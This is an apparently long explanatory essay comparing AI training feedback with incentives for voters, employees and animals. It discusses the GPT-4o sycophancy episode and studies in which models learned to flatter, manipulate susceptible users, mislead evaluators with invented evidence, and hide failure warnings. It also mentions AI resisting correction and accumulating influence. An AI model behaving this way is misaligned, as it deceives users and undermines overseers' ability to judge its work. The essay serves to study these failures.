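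Later researchers dispute that voters prefer relief. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a study by Short, Gilens and Mendelberg, who surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. When people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Most supported more spending on prevention even if it required sacrifices such as higher taxes. The researchers also examined referendums and concluded that people vote in line with these opinions. In another study they cite, the median respondent gave 48% of a $100 million disaster budget to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, preparedness received about 6% of the combined total.

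The two sets of findings can both be right. Survey respondents are told that prevention is an option, while a presidential election offers no separate vote on it and many voters may never hear of a local flood project. If so, the surveys suggest the main cause is what voters see, not what they want. Still, the stronger response to direct payments suggests that some voters reward a personal benefit over a larger public one. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparation.

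### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In language models, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of honesty or good advice. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day.

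OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and more recent data. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

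A simple calculation shows how reweighting could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 60% of users approve of it, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 90% approve. If *w* is the weight on user approval, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w*, and flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*.

The honest answer receives a higher reward when *w* is below 0.5. Raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore reverse which answer training favours, even if the users and the quality measure stayed the same.

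OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and use of the product compared well with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

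The trial with users was a poor check on a model that had learned from users' ratings. If people give a thumbs up to flattery during training, they will probably do the same in a trial. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode supports the claim that user approval can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of this model's sycophancy came from that signal.

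### Training on what users like

Researchers had already produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users in tasks such as giving advice and booking travel. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

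Targeting works because a policy can respond differently to different users. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 60% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible, but lowers it to 20% among the rest. A policy that manipulates everyone loses far more approval than it gains. One that manipulates only susceptible users raises overall approval from 60% to 60.6%, which would look like a small improvement to a developer who checked only the average.

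Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some cases but in others led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the study shows that training can produce manipulative behaviour but doesn't measure how many real users would fall for it.

Later work with real people suggests that users will reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training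 a model on those ratings would have rewarded the answers that left people less willing to reconcile.

By 2026, sycophancy was less common in some settings but had not disappeared. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. On such subjects, the model often has only the user's account and no agreed answer to check it against. The figures depend on the classifier's definition of sycophancy, so they aren't directly comparable with results from other companies.

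### Approval without correctness

A judge who wants correct answers can still reward misleading ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right.

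Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on programming. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests and were harder to read.

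Suppose 60% of the office assistant's jobs are correct, 20% contain an obvious mistake and 20% contain a hidden one. Users who reject only obvious mistakes accept 80% of jobs. If training replaces every obvious mistake with a hidden one, users accept every job, although still only 60% are correct. The assistant needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training removes the mistakes users catch.

The experiment used models from 2024 and evaluators with little time, so its percentages are poor predictions for current models. The problem doesn't depend on weak models. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find.

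### Judges who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A person sees only part of a run τ and forms a belief about the rest. Let *G*(τ) be the run's true value and *Ĝ*(τ) its judged value, which is the average of *G* over the runs the person thinks possible, weighted by how likely each seems. If people compare runs by their judged value and the developer assumes they saw each run in full, RLHF trains the agent to maximise *Ĝ* instead of *G*.

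Suppose the assistant has to import figures from another department, and the import fails 20% of the time. A successful import is worth 1. A failed one is worth 0 if the assistant warns the user and −1 if it doesn't, because someone will then rely on missing figures. The assistant can also attach a detailed log to each successful import. The log proves that the import worked, but the time the user spends reading it reduces the import's value by 0.15.

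When there is no warning or log, a trusting user is 95% sure that the import worked, and a doubtful user is 80% sure. The table gives averages over successful and failed imports.

| What the assistant does | True value | Judged by trusting user | Judged by doubtful user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives warnings, attaches no log | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Hides warnings, attaches no log | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
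| Gives warnings, attaches logs | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Training on the trusting user's judgements favours hiding the warnings, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation because the agent makes its work look better than it is. Training on the doubtful user's judgements favours attaching the logs, which they call overjustification because the agent puts more into proving its work than the proof is worth to the user. Neither user's judgements favour the best behaviour, which is to show the warnings and attach no logs.

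The doubtful user's belief is exactly right for an assistant that hides warnings, since 80% of its imports work, but too pessimistic for an honest assistant, whose silence means that the import succeeded. A user who can't tell the two assistants apart will misjudge at least one of them.

Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these problems must occur whenever the policy with the highest judged value isn't truly the best. On average, judged value minus true value equals

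overestimation − underestimation.

If a policy has a higher judged value than the best policy but a lower true value, then its judged value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. It must therefore make the person overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. This holds even if the person is careful and the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

A developer who knows what the person saw and what they believed about the rest can sometimes infer the true values. In other cases, different true values would produce the same judgements, so more feedback of the same kind wouldn't help. The theory also assumes that people judge as well as they can from what they see, so it applies better to the missed budget figure than to a user who enjoys flattery.

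### Pandering and sycophancy compared

Maskin and Tirole suggest that newspapers also pander when they confirm their readers' prejudices. Neither Maskin and Tirole nor OpenAI compares politicians with chatbots, so the comparison here is an analogy.

The two cases are most alike in how judges treat an unpopular answer. The mayor's voters accept the road unless they learn it was wrong, but accept the drain only if they learn it was right. A user who is convinced that a business plan is sound may likewise approve agreement immediately but disagreement only with strong proof. In both cases, quick feedback on results makes the unpopular answer safer to give.

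A politician can choose the right policy today because she expects voters to know the results by election day. But a model that only learns from past verdicts needs ratings given after the consequences are known, because the prospect of a later judgement won't change its behaviour. A model that already tries to win its grader's approval could respond to that prospect as the politician does.

A pandering politician also believes that another policy would be better. A sycophantic model may know that the user is wrong, but training can make it agree with users even if it has never worked out who is right, so asking for its true opinion may achieve little.

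In the 2001 model, a mayor with a safe lead doesn't pander, because he can make an unpopular decision and still win. But when an assistant is rewarded for each thumbs up, every approval that flattery earns makes flattery more likely, however popular the assistant already is, unless another part of the reward opposes it.

A chatbot can also give every user a different answer in private, whereas the mayor has to build either the road or the drain, and everyone can see which. The closest political equivalent in the evidence above is direct disaster relief, which lets a government please particular people, but a model can adjust to each person with almost no extra work.

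The 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain* trained language models to write campaign messages that would win over simulated voters. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Real voters might react differently, and winning votes with a message isn't the same as governing. But the training rewarded only persuasion, and false claims increased despite instructions to stay truthful.

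## Employers, animal trainers and voters compared

Voters who can only keep or replace an officeholder have one means of influence. Employers can also vary pay, and animal trainers can choose which actions to reward and how often. Economists and psychologists have studied these methods for decades, mostly without AI in mind, so this section's comparisons with learned agents are analogies unless a source makes the comparison itself.

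### Pay and the informativeness principle

An employer who can't see how hard someone works can base pay on results, but results also depend on luck. Most employees dislike risk, so they want higher average pay when their wage is uncertain. The employer therefore wants pay to depend closely on effort and as little as possible on luck.

Suppose an employer bases pay on a result *x* and could also use another signal *y*. Holmström (1979) showed in *Moral hazard and observability* that both sides can gain from using *y* if and only if it carries information about effort that *x* doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider the principle the most robust result in the study of moral hazard.

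In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a formula for an employee who chooses between high and low effort. The best wage *s*(*x*) after result *x* satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ(1 − *f*_L(*x*)/*f*_H(*x*)).

Here *u*′ is how much the employee values a little extra pay, and *f*_H and *f*_L are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets the strength of the incentive. The employee gets a bonus for results more likely under high effort and a penalty for results more likely under low effort.

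The formula can show how much a yes-or-no verdict throws away. As an example with new figures, suppose an office worker's month is excellent, adequate or poor. With hard work the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and with little effort they are 10%, 30% and 60%. The worker's satisfaction with a wage is twice its square root, and hard work lowers satisfaction by 20. If a fixed wage of 2,500 would be enough when the employer could see effort, the cheapest schemes when she can't are these:

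| What the employer records | Pay if excellent | Pay if adequate | Pay if poor | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three grades | 3,265 | 2,500 | 1,033 | 2,589 |
| Only whether the month was at least adequate | 3,025 | 3,025 | 900 | 2,600 |
| Only whether the month was excellent | 3,906 | 1,406 | 1,406 | 2,656 |

The position of the pass mark matters more here than the number of grades. A yes-or-no verdict costs the employer only 11 more than three grades if adequate months pass, but 67 more if they fail. A poor month is strong evidence of low effort, and under the stricter pass mark the employer can't tell it from an adequate one.

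In some cases a yes-or-no verdict loses no useful information. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, the repair bill adds no information about care beyond the fact that an accident happened. The best insurance policy then charges the driver a fixed sum after any accident and covers the rest.

Holmström also found that when an extra signal is informative, some yes-or-no version of it usually is too. He suggested that this partly explains why simple contracts are so common. An employer can save further by checking only after bad results, or at random. Random checks would work better for the office assistant, because a user who opens the spreadsheet only when the papers look wrong will never catch a plausible figure from last year.

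Under the same principle, pay should sometimes depend on things the employee can't control. A rise in the oil price lifts the profits of nearly every oil company, so an oil executive's bonus should depend on how the company did compared with its rivals. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often don't include this comparison. Holmström warns against removing the oil price from their pay entirely, because executives should take it into account when they invest. Like comparison with rivals, group comparison in machine learning removes a shared influence from the verdict, in this case the difficulty of the question.

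The principle changes if the agent can precisely adjust every measure as well as its effort, because extra measures help only if they give more information about the outcome the principal values. A coding model that can edit its own tests is closer to this case than to that of an employee who can only choose how hard to work.

### One measured task and one unmeasured

Most jobs have several parts, and strong pay incentives for one part can lead workers to neglect the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills tested.

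Suppose that a test measures drill perfectly but nothing measures discussion. The best bonus for each extra unit of drill is then

*B*₁ − *kB*₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more drill and a little more discussion, and *k* is the amount of discussion that each unit of drill displaces. If an extra hour of drill is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of discussion, and an hour of discussion is worth 12, the bonus should be 10 − 6 = 4. If an hour of discussion is worth 20, the bonus should be zero. Above that, the school would want to penalise high scores, but a teacher can easily lower scores on purpose, so the best it can do is pay no bonus at all.

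Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best contract between a homeowner and a contractor can be a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In their model, the homeowner can measure how quickly the work is finished but not how carefully, and work done without any care is worthless. The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and can divide time freely between speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends no time on care. With a fixed price, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes.

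Some business practices fit this theory. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food companies let franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales revenue but typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentives. The difference makes sense if a franchise owner also profits from the restaurant's long-term value, which a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect.

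Measurement can also be precise but wrong. In a version from Holmström's lecture, the agent's score is the sum of real work and manipulation, and only real work benefits the principal. Suppose that an amount *e* of either activity costs the agent *e*²/2 and that each point on the score earns α. The agent then does α of each, and the two sides' combined gain is

α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α².

The gain is largest, at 0.25, when α is one half. When α is 1, the principal pays the full value of a unit of real work for every point, and the cost of manipulation cancels the gain.

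Holmström cites Wells Fargo as a real case. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling extra products and kept tightening their targets, until some opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but led to $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation.

A coarse reward can sometimes limit this kind of harm. If teachers earn a bonus once their class reaches a pass mark, those whose classes have reached it gain nothing from further drill and can turn to discussion. Teachers whose classes are just below the mark have an incentive to drill more, so the benefit depends on most classes passing comfortably.

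The argument only partly applies to trained models. A model has no working day to divide, although a limit on the length of its answers can force a trade-off between two goals. Weak rewards leave its unmeasured behaviour close to what it was when training began, which helps if that behaviour was good. The contractor on a fixed price uses his freedom to do what the homeowner asks, but a model will do this only if earlier training taught it to.

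### The threat of dismissal

Employers share one lever with voters, since they can also remove the agent. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, ask when the threat of dismissal is enough to make people work. A worker who shirks avoids the cost of effort, *e*, but the employer catches shirkers at a rate *q* and dismisses them. The worker therefore makes the effort only if

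*q* × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ *e*.

Let *w* be the wage and *w*₀ the unemployment benefit. A job is worth *w* − *e* − *w*₀ more per year than unemployment. This advantage ends when the employee loses the job for some other reason, at rate *b*, or when an unemployed person would have found another job, at rate *a*. With an interest rate *r*, the difference in value is (*w* − *e* − *w*₀)/(*a* + *b* + *r*), so the wage must satisfy

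*w* ≥ *w*₀ + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*a* + *b* + *r*).

For example, suppose effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10,000 a year, the unemployment benefit is $10,000, 10% of workers lose their jobs each year for other reasons and the interest rate is 5%.

| Average time before a shirker is caught | Average time to find a new job | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | $31,500 |
| 2 years | 1 year | $43,000 |
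| 1 year | 3 months | $61,500 |

If dismissed workers could find a similar job immediately, no wage would be high enough to deter shirking. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, every company raises wages to make its jobs worth keeping. Companies hire fewer people at these higher wages, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a punishment. In other models, having to take a worse-paid job can be the punishment instead.

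The model resembles Barro's account of politicians, in which salaries must also make office worth keeping. All workers are identical, as politicians are in Ferejohn's model, so dismissal is only a punishment, and the next employer learns nothing from it about the worker's character.

Employers can make up for rare checks with larger penalties. Holmström notes that a tiny chance of a precise check can be sufficient if penalties can be large enough. This works because an employee can foresee a penalty that has never happened. A learned agent that has only reinforced habits responds only to penalties it has received. If a developer checks one job in 1,000, such an agent will misbehave about 1,000 times on average before its first penalty.

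A larger penalty doesn't shorten that wait, and it may not affect the agent more strongly either. If one of eight attempts is penalised and the other seven earn equal rewards, GRPO gives the penalised attempt an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### All-or-nothing bonuses

Many employers pay a fixed bonus for reaching a target and nothing for missing it. This is as coarse as a click on accept or reject, but theory can justify it under some conditions.

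In an example from the economist James Mirrlees, which Holmström explains, results vary around the employee's effort according to a bell curve. A result far below average is then overwhelming evidence of low effort. The employer can set a very low bar with a very harsh penalty, which almost never falls on someone who works hard, and do almost as well as if effort were visible.

Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic because it assumes that the employee chooses an effort level once and then waits. A salesperson with a monthly target can watch the total. If the target is already met, or is out of reach near the end of the month, the salesperson may delay sales to get a head start on the next month's target. An employer can avoid this by paying the same commission on every sale, so that the reward for one more sale never depends on the total so far. Like the salesperson, the incumbent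 in Ferejohn's model gives up when the standard is too high, but voters can't reward each unit of performance separately.

Targets are common despite their drawbacks. *Binary Payment Schemes* (Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, 2010) explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In its model, employees compare their pay with every amount they thought they might get. An earlier version, *The Optimality of Simple Contracts* (2008), gives the example of an employee who earns $5,000 for good performance, $4,400 for mediocre and $4,000 for bad. If the employee's performance is mediocre, they feel both a gain of $400 over the lowest amount and a loss of $600 from the highest. The employer has to compensate employees for the losses they expect to feel, and each additional level of pay creates more chances of a loss.

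The office worker with three grades shows how this leads to a single bonus. Hard work raises the chance of a month that is at least adequate from 40% to 80%, and the chance of an excellent month from 10% to 50%. A $100 bonus at either threshold therefore adds $40 to the average reward for working hard. The expected feeling of loss is proportional to the chance of getting the bonus multiplied by the chance of missing it. With hard work, this product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the lower threshold and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the upper one. The employer does best to put the whole bonus at the lower threshold, because moving any of it to the upper one increases the expected loss but not the incentive.

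This may be why many bonuses reward acceptable work instead of outstanding work. The exact result requires an employee who is loss-averse but otherwise doesn't mind risk, though Herweg and colleagues show that it still holds with a small amount of ordinary risk aversion.

They also find that an employer can gain by ignoring information. If employees are very loss-averse and the employer sees only pass or fail, the employer may be able to get full effort or none, but nothing in between. Sometimes overlooking a failure can make intermediate effort possible, and may even let the employer pay less for the same effort. In Holmström's standard model, by contrast, random pay only adds risk.

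The argument for all-or-nothing bonuses depends on people's aversion to missing one. A model trained to maximise its average reward has no such aversion unless a developer builds one in, so the argument is not a reason to give learned agents all-or-nothing rewards.

### Rewards that come only sometimes

An animal trainer's treats work differently from pay, because they can change an animal's habits without any promise about the future. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how the frequency of such rewards affects behaviour after the rewards stop.

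In a typical experiment, an animal first earns a reward for some action, either every time or only sometimes. The experimenter then withdraws the reward and measures how long the animal keeps trying. The decline of the action is called extinction. Animals that earned a reward only sometimes usually persist longer, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions* describes the effect in many species and a wide range of conditions, including several kinds of experiment with birds.

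In *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)*, each rat ran down an alley twice a day for ten days and found food on half of its runs, in an irregular order. The researchers then tested how the rats behaved without food. They treated it as well established that occasional rewards make behaviour last longer and used the procedure to compare rats with one another, so the experiment doesn't itself show that effect.

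Rewarding every correct action still helps at the start. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies this research to teaching people with autism, explains that constant rewards speed up learning, but the behaviour disappears quickly once the rewards stop. Rewards given after an unpredictable number of actions produce steadier and more persistent behaviour. A trainer can therefore reward every success until the animal has learned the action, then reward it less often.

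One of several explanations is that an animal used to occasional rewards needs longer to notice that they have stopped. If food came on half of all runs, five runs in a row without food would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If food came on one run in ten, 33 empty runs in a row would be about as unlikely. An animal that always found food would have good evidence of a change after a single empty run. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a version of this explanation based on the number of expected rewards the animal has missed.

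Another explanation is that the animal learns to carry on after disappointment. A rat that finds food on only some runs has been rewarded for continuing after an empty one, which never happens to a rat that finds food every time. A third explanation is that frustration becomes part of the setting in which the animal has learned to respond.

The evidence on partial reinforcement comes mainly from animals, as *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* points out. Slot machines are the usual human example, because players continue through long runs of losses. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a finding that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding when rewards end, but it also cites a warning that the evidence from gambling is sparse.

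Whether learned agents show a similar effect is an open question. *Affective–associative two-process theory* models the effect computationally to explain the behaviour of living subjects. It doesn't show that the effect appears in agents trained for other purposes, and common training algorithms give no general reason to expect it.

One of the simplest learning rules predicts the opposite, that an agent rewarded only some of the time gives up sooner once rewards stop. Suppose an agent estimates the reward for an action, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives, and keeps acting while the estimate is at least 0.2. If the action always earned 1 before rewards stopped, the agent quits after 16 unrewarded tries. If it earned 1 half the time, the estimate starts at about 0.5 and the agent quits after nine.

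Policy-gradient training can leave a habit in place for reasons unrelated to the earlier reward schedule. The habit persists whenever unrewarded attempts produce no update. This happens when rewards are 1 or 0 with no baseline, or when attempts are compared within a group and all of them earn 0. A habit also persists in any released model whose training has ended. To test whether partial reward makes habits last longer in models, as it does in animals, a developer could reward one copy of a model for every instance of a habit and another for half of them, until both copies showed it equally often. The developer could then train both copies against the habit and compare how long it lasted in each.

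### Economic theory applied to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions for AI are incomplete for many of the same reasons as employment contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, and nobody can write one. Contract writers fail to foresee some events, decide that others aren't worth describing, and leave out things that no court could verify. Developers similarly overlook side effects, save engineering effort, and omit goals they don't know how to express as a reward.

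Contracts and rewards may also have gaps left on purpose, since the parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, and a developer may plan to revise the reward. The paper also draws the multitask lesson that a narrow focus on measurable performance can make unmeasured performance worse.

The main difference is that laws, customs and other people's reactions fill the gaps in an employment contract. An office worker arranging a budget meeting knows not to read colleagues' private messages to find a free date, although no contract mentions it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can fill gaps as people do. Language models have since learned a good deal about such norms from text, but a model that knows a norm may still break it when a reward favours doing so.

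The paper acknowledges that its ideas about more strategic AI are more speculative. If a contract turns out to be a mistake, the employer may have to pay the employee to accept a new one. Likewise, an AI that wanted to keep its original reward function might need some inducement to accept a correction. Developers don't need to offer an inducement to a model they can simply retrain.

Others have used economic theory to estimate how dangerous AI could become. When a principal can't see everything an agent does, the agent can often gain more than the minimum it would need to do the job. Economists call the excess an agency rent. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that research on agency gives strong evidence against rents large enough to be catastrophic. He was criticising a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied that the scenario requires only ordinary rents. Christiano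 worries that AI systems would accumulate these rents and later use them to compete with people for influence.

Economic models can't settle this dispute, because they usually end when the job is done and the agent has its reward. They are even less informative about accidents, since most assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. A company that rewards an AI for cutting carbon emissions might not know that a chemical process could cut them by poisoning everyone. If such an action is added to a model, the bad result follows immediately, but this doesn't show whether a real AI would have such an action available.

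Very few principal-agent models include a principal who is less capable than the agent, most assume that someone can enforce the contract, and their conclusions often depend on small details of the task. They are therefore more useful for explaining particular failures, such as neglect of unmeasured work, than for predicting how much harm AI will do overall. Economic theory still suggests that agents will gain larger rents when they are harder to monitor and smaller rents when they compete with similar agents. Developers can create such competitors by copying an AI model.

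### Four kinds of principal

The table compares typical cases. It combines research from separate fields, none of which makes the whole comparison.

| | Voters | Employers | Animal trainers | Developers of learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they judge | Once a term | From daily supervision to a yearly review | Often within moments of an action, then less often | After each training episode if a program judges, far less often if people do |
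| How finely they judge | Keep or replace | From dismissal to a separate payment for each unit of work | Usually a treat or nothing, sometimes more or less praise | Often pass or fail, or the better of two answers, though detailed scores are possible |
| What they see | Results mixed with luck, and some decisions | Results and part of the work | The behaviour itself | Potentially every recorded step, though a rater may see only the finished work |
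| Whether they can commit in advance | Hardly, because voters choose afresh at each election | Partly, through contracts and concern for their reputation | Seldom necessary, because the animal learns from past rewards | Yes for an automatic reward rule, less so for a decision to release or withdraw a model |
| Whether the verdict changes the agent | It changes who holds office, and politicians adapt if they expect it | It changes pay or employment, and workers adapt both by planning and by habit | Yes, through learning | Yes, training changes the model's parameters, but withdrawing a model doesn't |

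## Designing feedback for human oversight

The developer of the office assistant has alternatives to a single accept-or-reject click at the end of each job. Users could give separate marks or reasons, judge only the runs hardest to predict, or respond earlier or later. These changes can supply information that a click leaves out, but they take time and sometimes reduce performance.

### Separate marks for separate qualities

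If the user rejects budget papers that contain both a wrong figure and a curt invitation, the click doesn't show which fault mattered. Separate marks for the figure and the invitation would show this. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues applied this idea to language models by training several reward models, each for a different category of error. For the budget papers, one model might score factual errors and another missing items.

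Torne and colleagues let people name the qualities they judged. In a toast-serving task, one robot run might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers the toast but handles it unhygienically with its gripper. People compared 295 pairs of runs and made over 1,477 judgements on 41 qualities, or about five judgements per pair. Their standards rose as the robots improved. When judging robots that folded shorts, an annotator first looked at whether each fold happened, and later at wrinkles and alignment. The dog trainers' standards also depended on what they had seen before, but their single slider couldn't record which standard they were using.

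In simulation, Torne and colleagues also tested a version that collected the same number of comparisons but asked only which run was better overall. When robots had to put two objects into the correct containers, separate marks led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Separate marks helped much more when the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The example runs were fast on the left peg and slow on the right, so none showed the desired behaviour. With separate marks for speed and position, the robot learned to combine the two, and its throughput was 1.19, compared with 0.73 for overall preferences.

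Each separate judgement was about 50% faster than an overall comparison, because the annotator had to watch the two videos only once. Five judgements per pair would still take roughly two and a half to three and a half times as long as one overall comparison.

A rubric is a checklist with a weight for each item. A person or a language model marks the work against it, and the total becomes the reward. Suppose an agent is preparing a meeting. Correct figures in the papers earn four points, and a large enough room, a full agenda and a polite invitation earn two each. If the agent's only fault is using last year's budget figure, it scores six. It also scores six if the figures are correct but the room is cramped and the invitation is curt, although the user may find the first result useless. The developer could avoid this by giving no reward unless the figures are right. Qualities that nobody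 thought to list are harder to protect, and an agent may neglect them just as teachers paid for test scores may neglect discussion.

### Reasons for a verdict

The reason a person gives for a judgement can show both what they cared about and how much it should count. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested this in a car-racing game. They trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives, and a person drove in it for about five minutes to produce examples. The person then watched pairs of short clips and said whether each was safe, meaning the car stayed off the grass. The person had to choose the better clip only if both were safe.

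In ordinary preference training, the label is 1 if the person prefers the first clip and 0 if they prefer the second. Kazantzidis and colleagues kept these labels for pairs in which only one clip was safe. If both were safe, they used 0.75 and 0.25 instead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 fits best when the first clip's total score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. No finite difference fits a label of 1 perfectly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The reward model therefore learns larger differences for safety than for speed.

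After 500 comparisons, cars trained on preferences and reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. They slowed down for bends and scored lower in the game than the best version trained without reasons. Giving a reason raised the average time per comparison only slightly, from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds.

Reasons also made some wrong answers less harmful. The researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both cars had stayed on the road. The car trained with reasons still kept almost entirely off the grass, while the other versions did much worse. A wrong answer for such a pair changes the label only from 0.75 to 0.25, rather than from 1 to 0. But every version failed when more than about 15% of the answers about safety were wrong.

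When a task involves several dangers, someone has to rank them. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the most serious danger in a pair of clips determined the weight of the answer. A car trained to treat grass as worse than potholes almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Ranking potholes as worse had the opposite effect. Unlike a rubric that adds up points, this method doesn't let several small merits cancel a serious fault when it labels a pair.

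A written comment can give more information than a reason picked from a list. If the user writes "take the figures from this year's spreadsheet", a language model can read the comment and redo the job immediately, but this doesn't change the model's parameters. To train on the comment, the developer has to turn it into something like a score, a corrected answer or a direction for improvement.

In the billiards task of Schiavi and colleagues, 500 to 1,000 directions cut the required training steps by about a third. In navigation, 350 to 500 directions were enough to guide learning, but so were 50 to 100 demonstrations, probably because heading straight for the goal is easy to imitate. When a person can easily show the right behaviour, commenting on the agent's attempts may be a slow way to teach it.

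### Choosing what to ask about

A question wastes a person's time if the developer can already predict the answer. A developer can learn the most from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as the entropy formula shows. Active querying uses this principle to choose which behaviour the person should judge.

In the method of Erskine and colleagues, the agent measures its uncertainty after each episode by combining past verdicts with its own experience of the results. Suppose there are only two rooms, neither favoured at the start, and past verdicts favour the large one by 4 to 1. If the agent's experience favours the large room by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 36 to 1 and its uncertainty is about 0.18 bits. If its experience favours the small room by 4 to 1, the combined odds are even and its uncertainty is one bit, so this is the better case to ask about.

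Erskine and colleagues report the clearest improvements in tasks where each action has a predictable result, because uncertainty is easier to measure and resolve in those tasks. The tests used simulated trainers, and real trainers may tire of difficult questions.

An agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of can also ask the wrong questions. If users are evenly divided between blue and grey headings, the agent could ask about headings forever without becoming surer. If it was wrongly confident in last year's budget figure, it would never ask about it. Asking about a few randomly chosen steps as well would give the user some chance to catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

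Finding informative examples can take a long time. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their method, in which a person drove in a simulator for five minutes, with an earlier one, in which software searched for the most informative driving clips for training the reward model. The search took over three minutes per clip, or about four hours for 75 clips. The person produced more varied examples, partly by visiting dangerous places on purpose. Cars trained on the person's examples also scored higher, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

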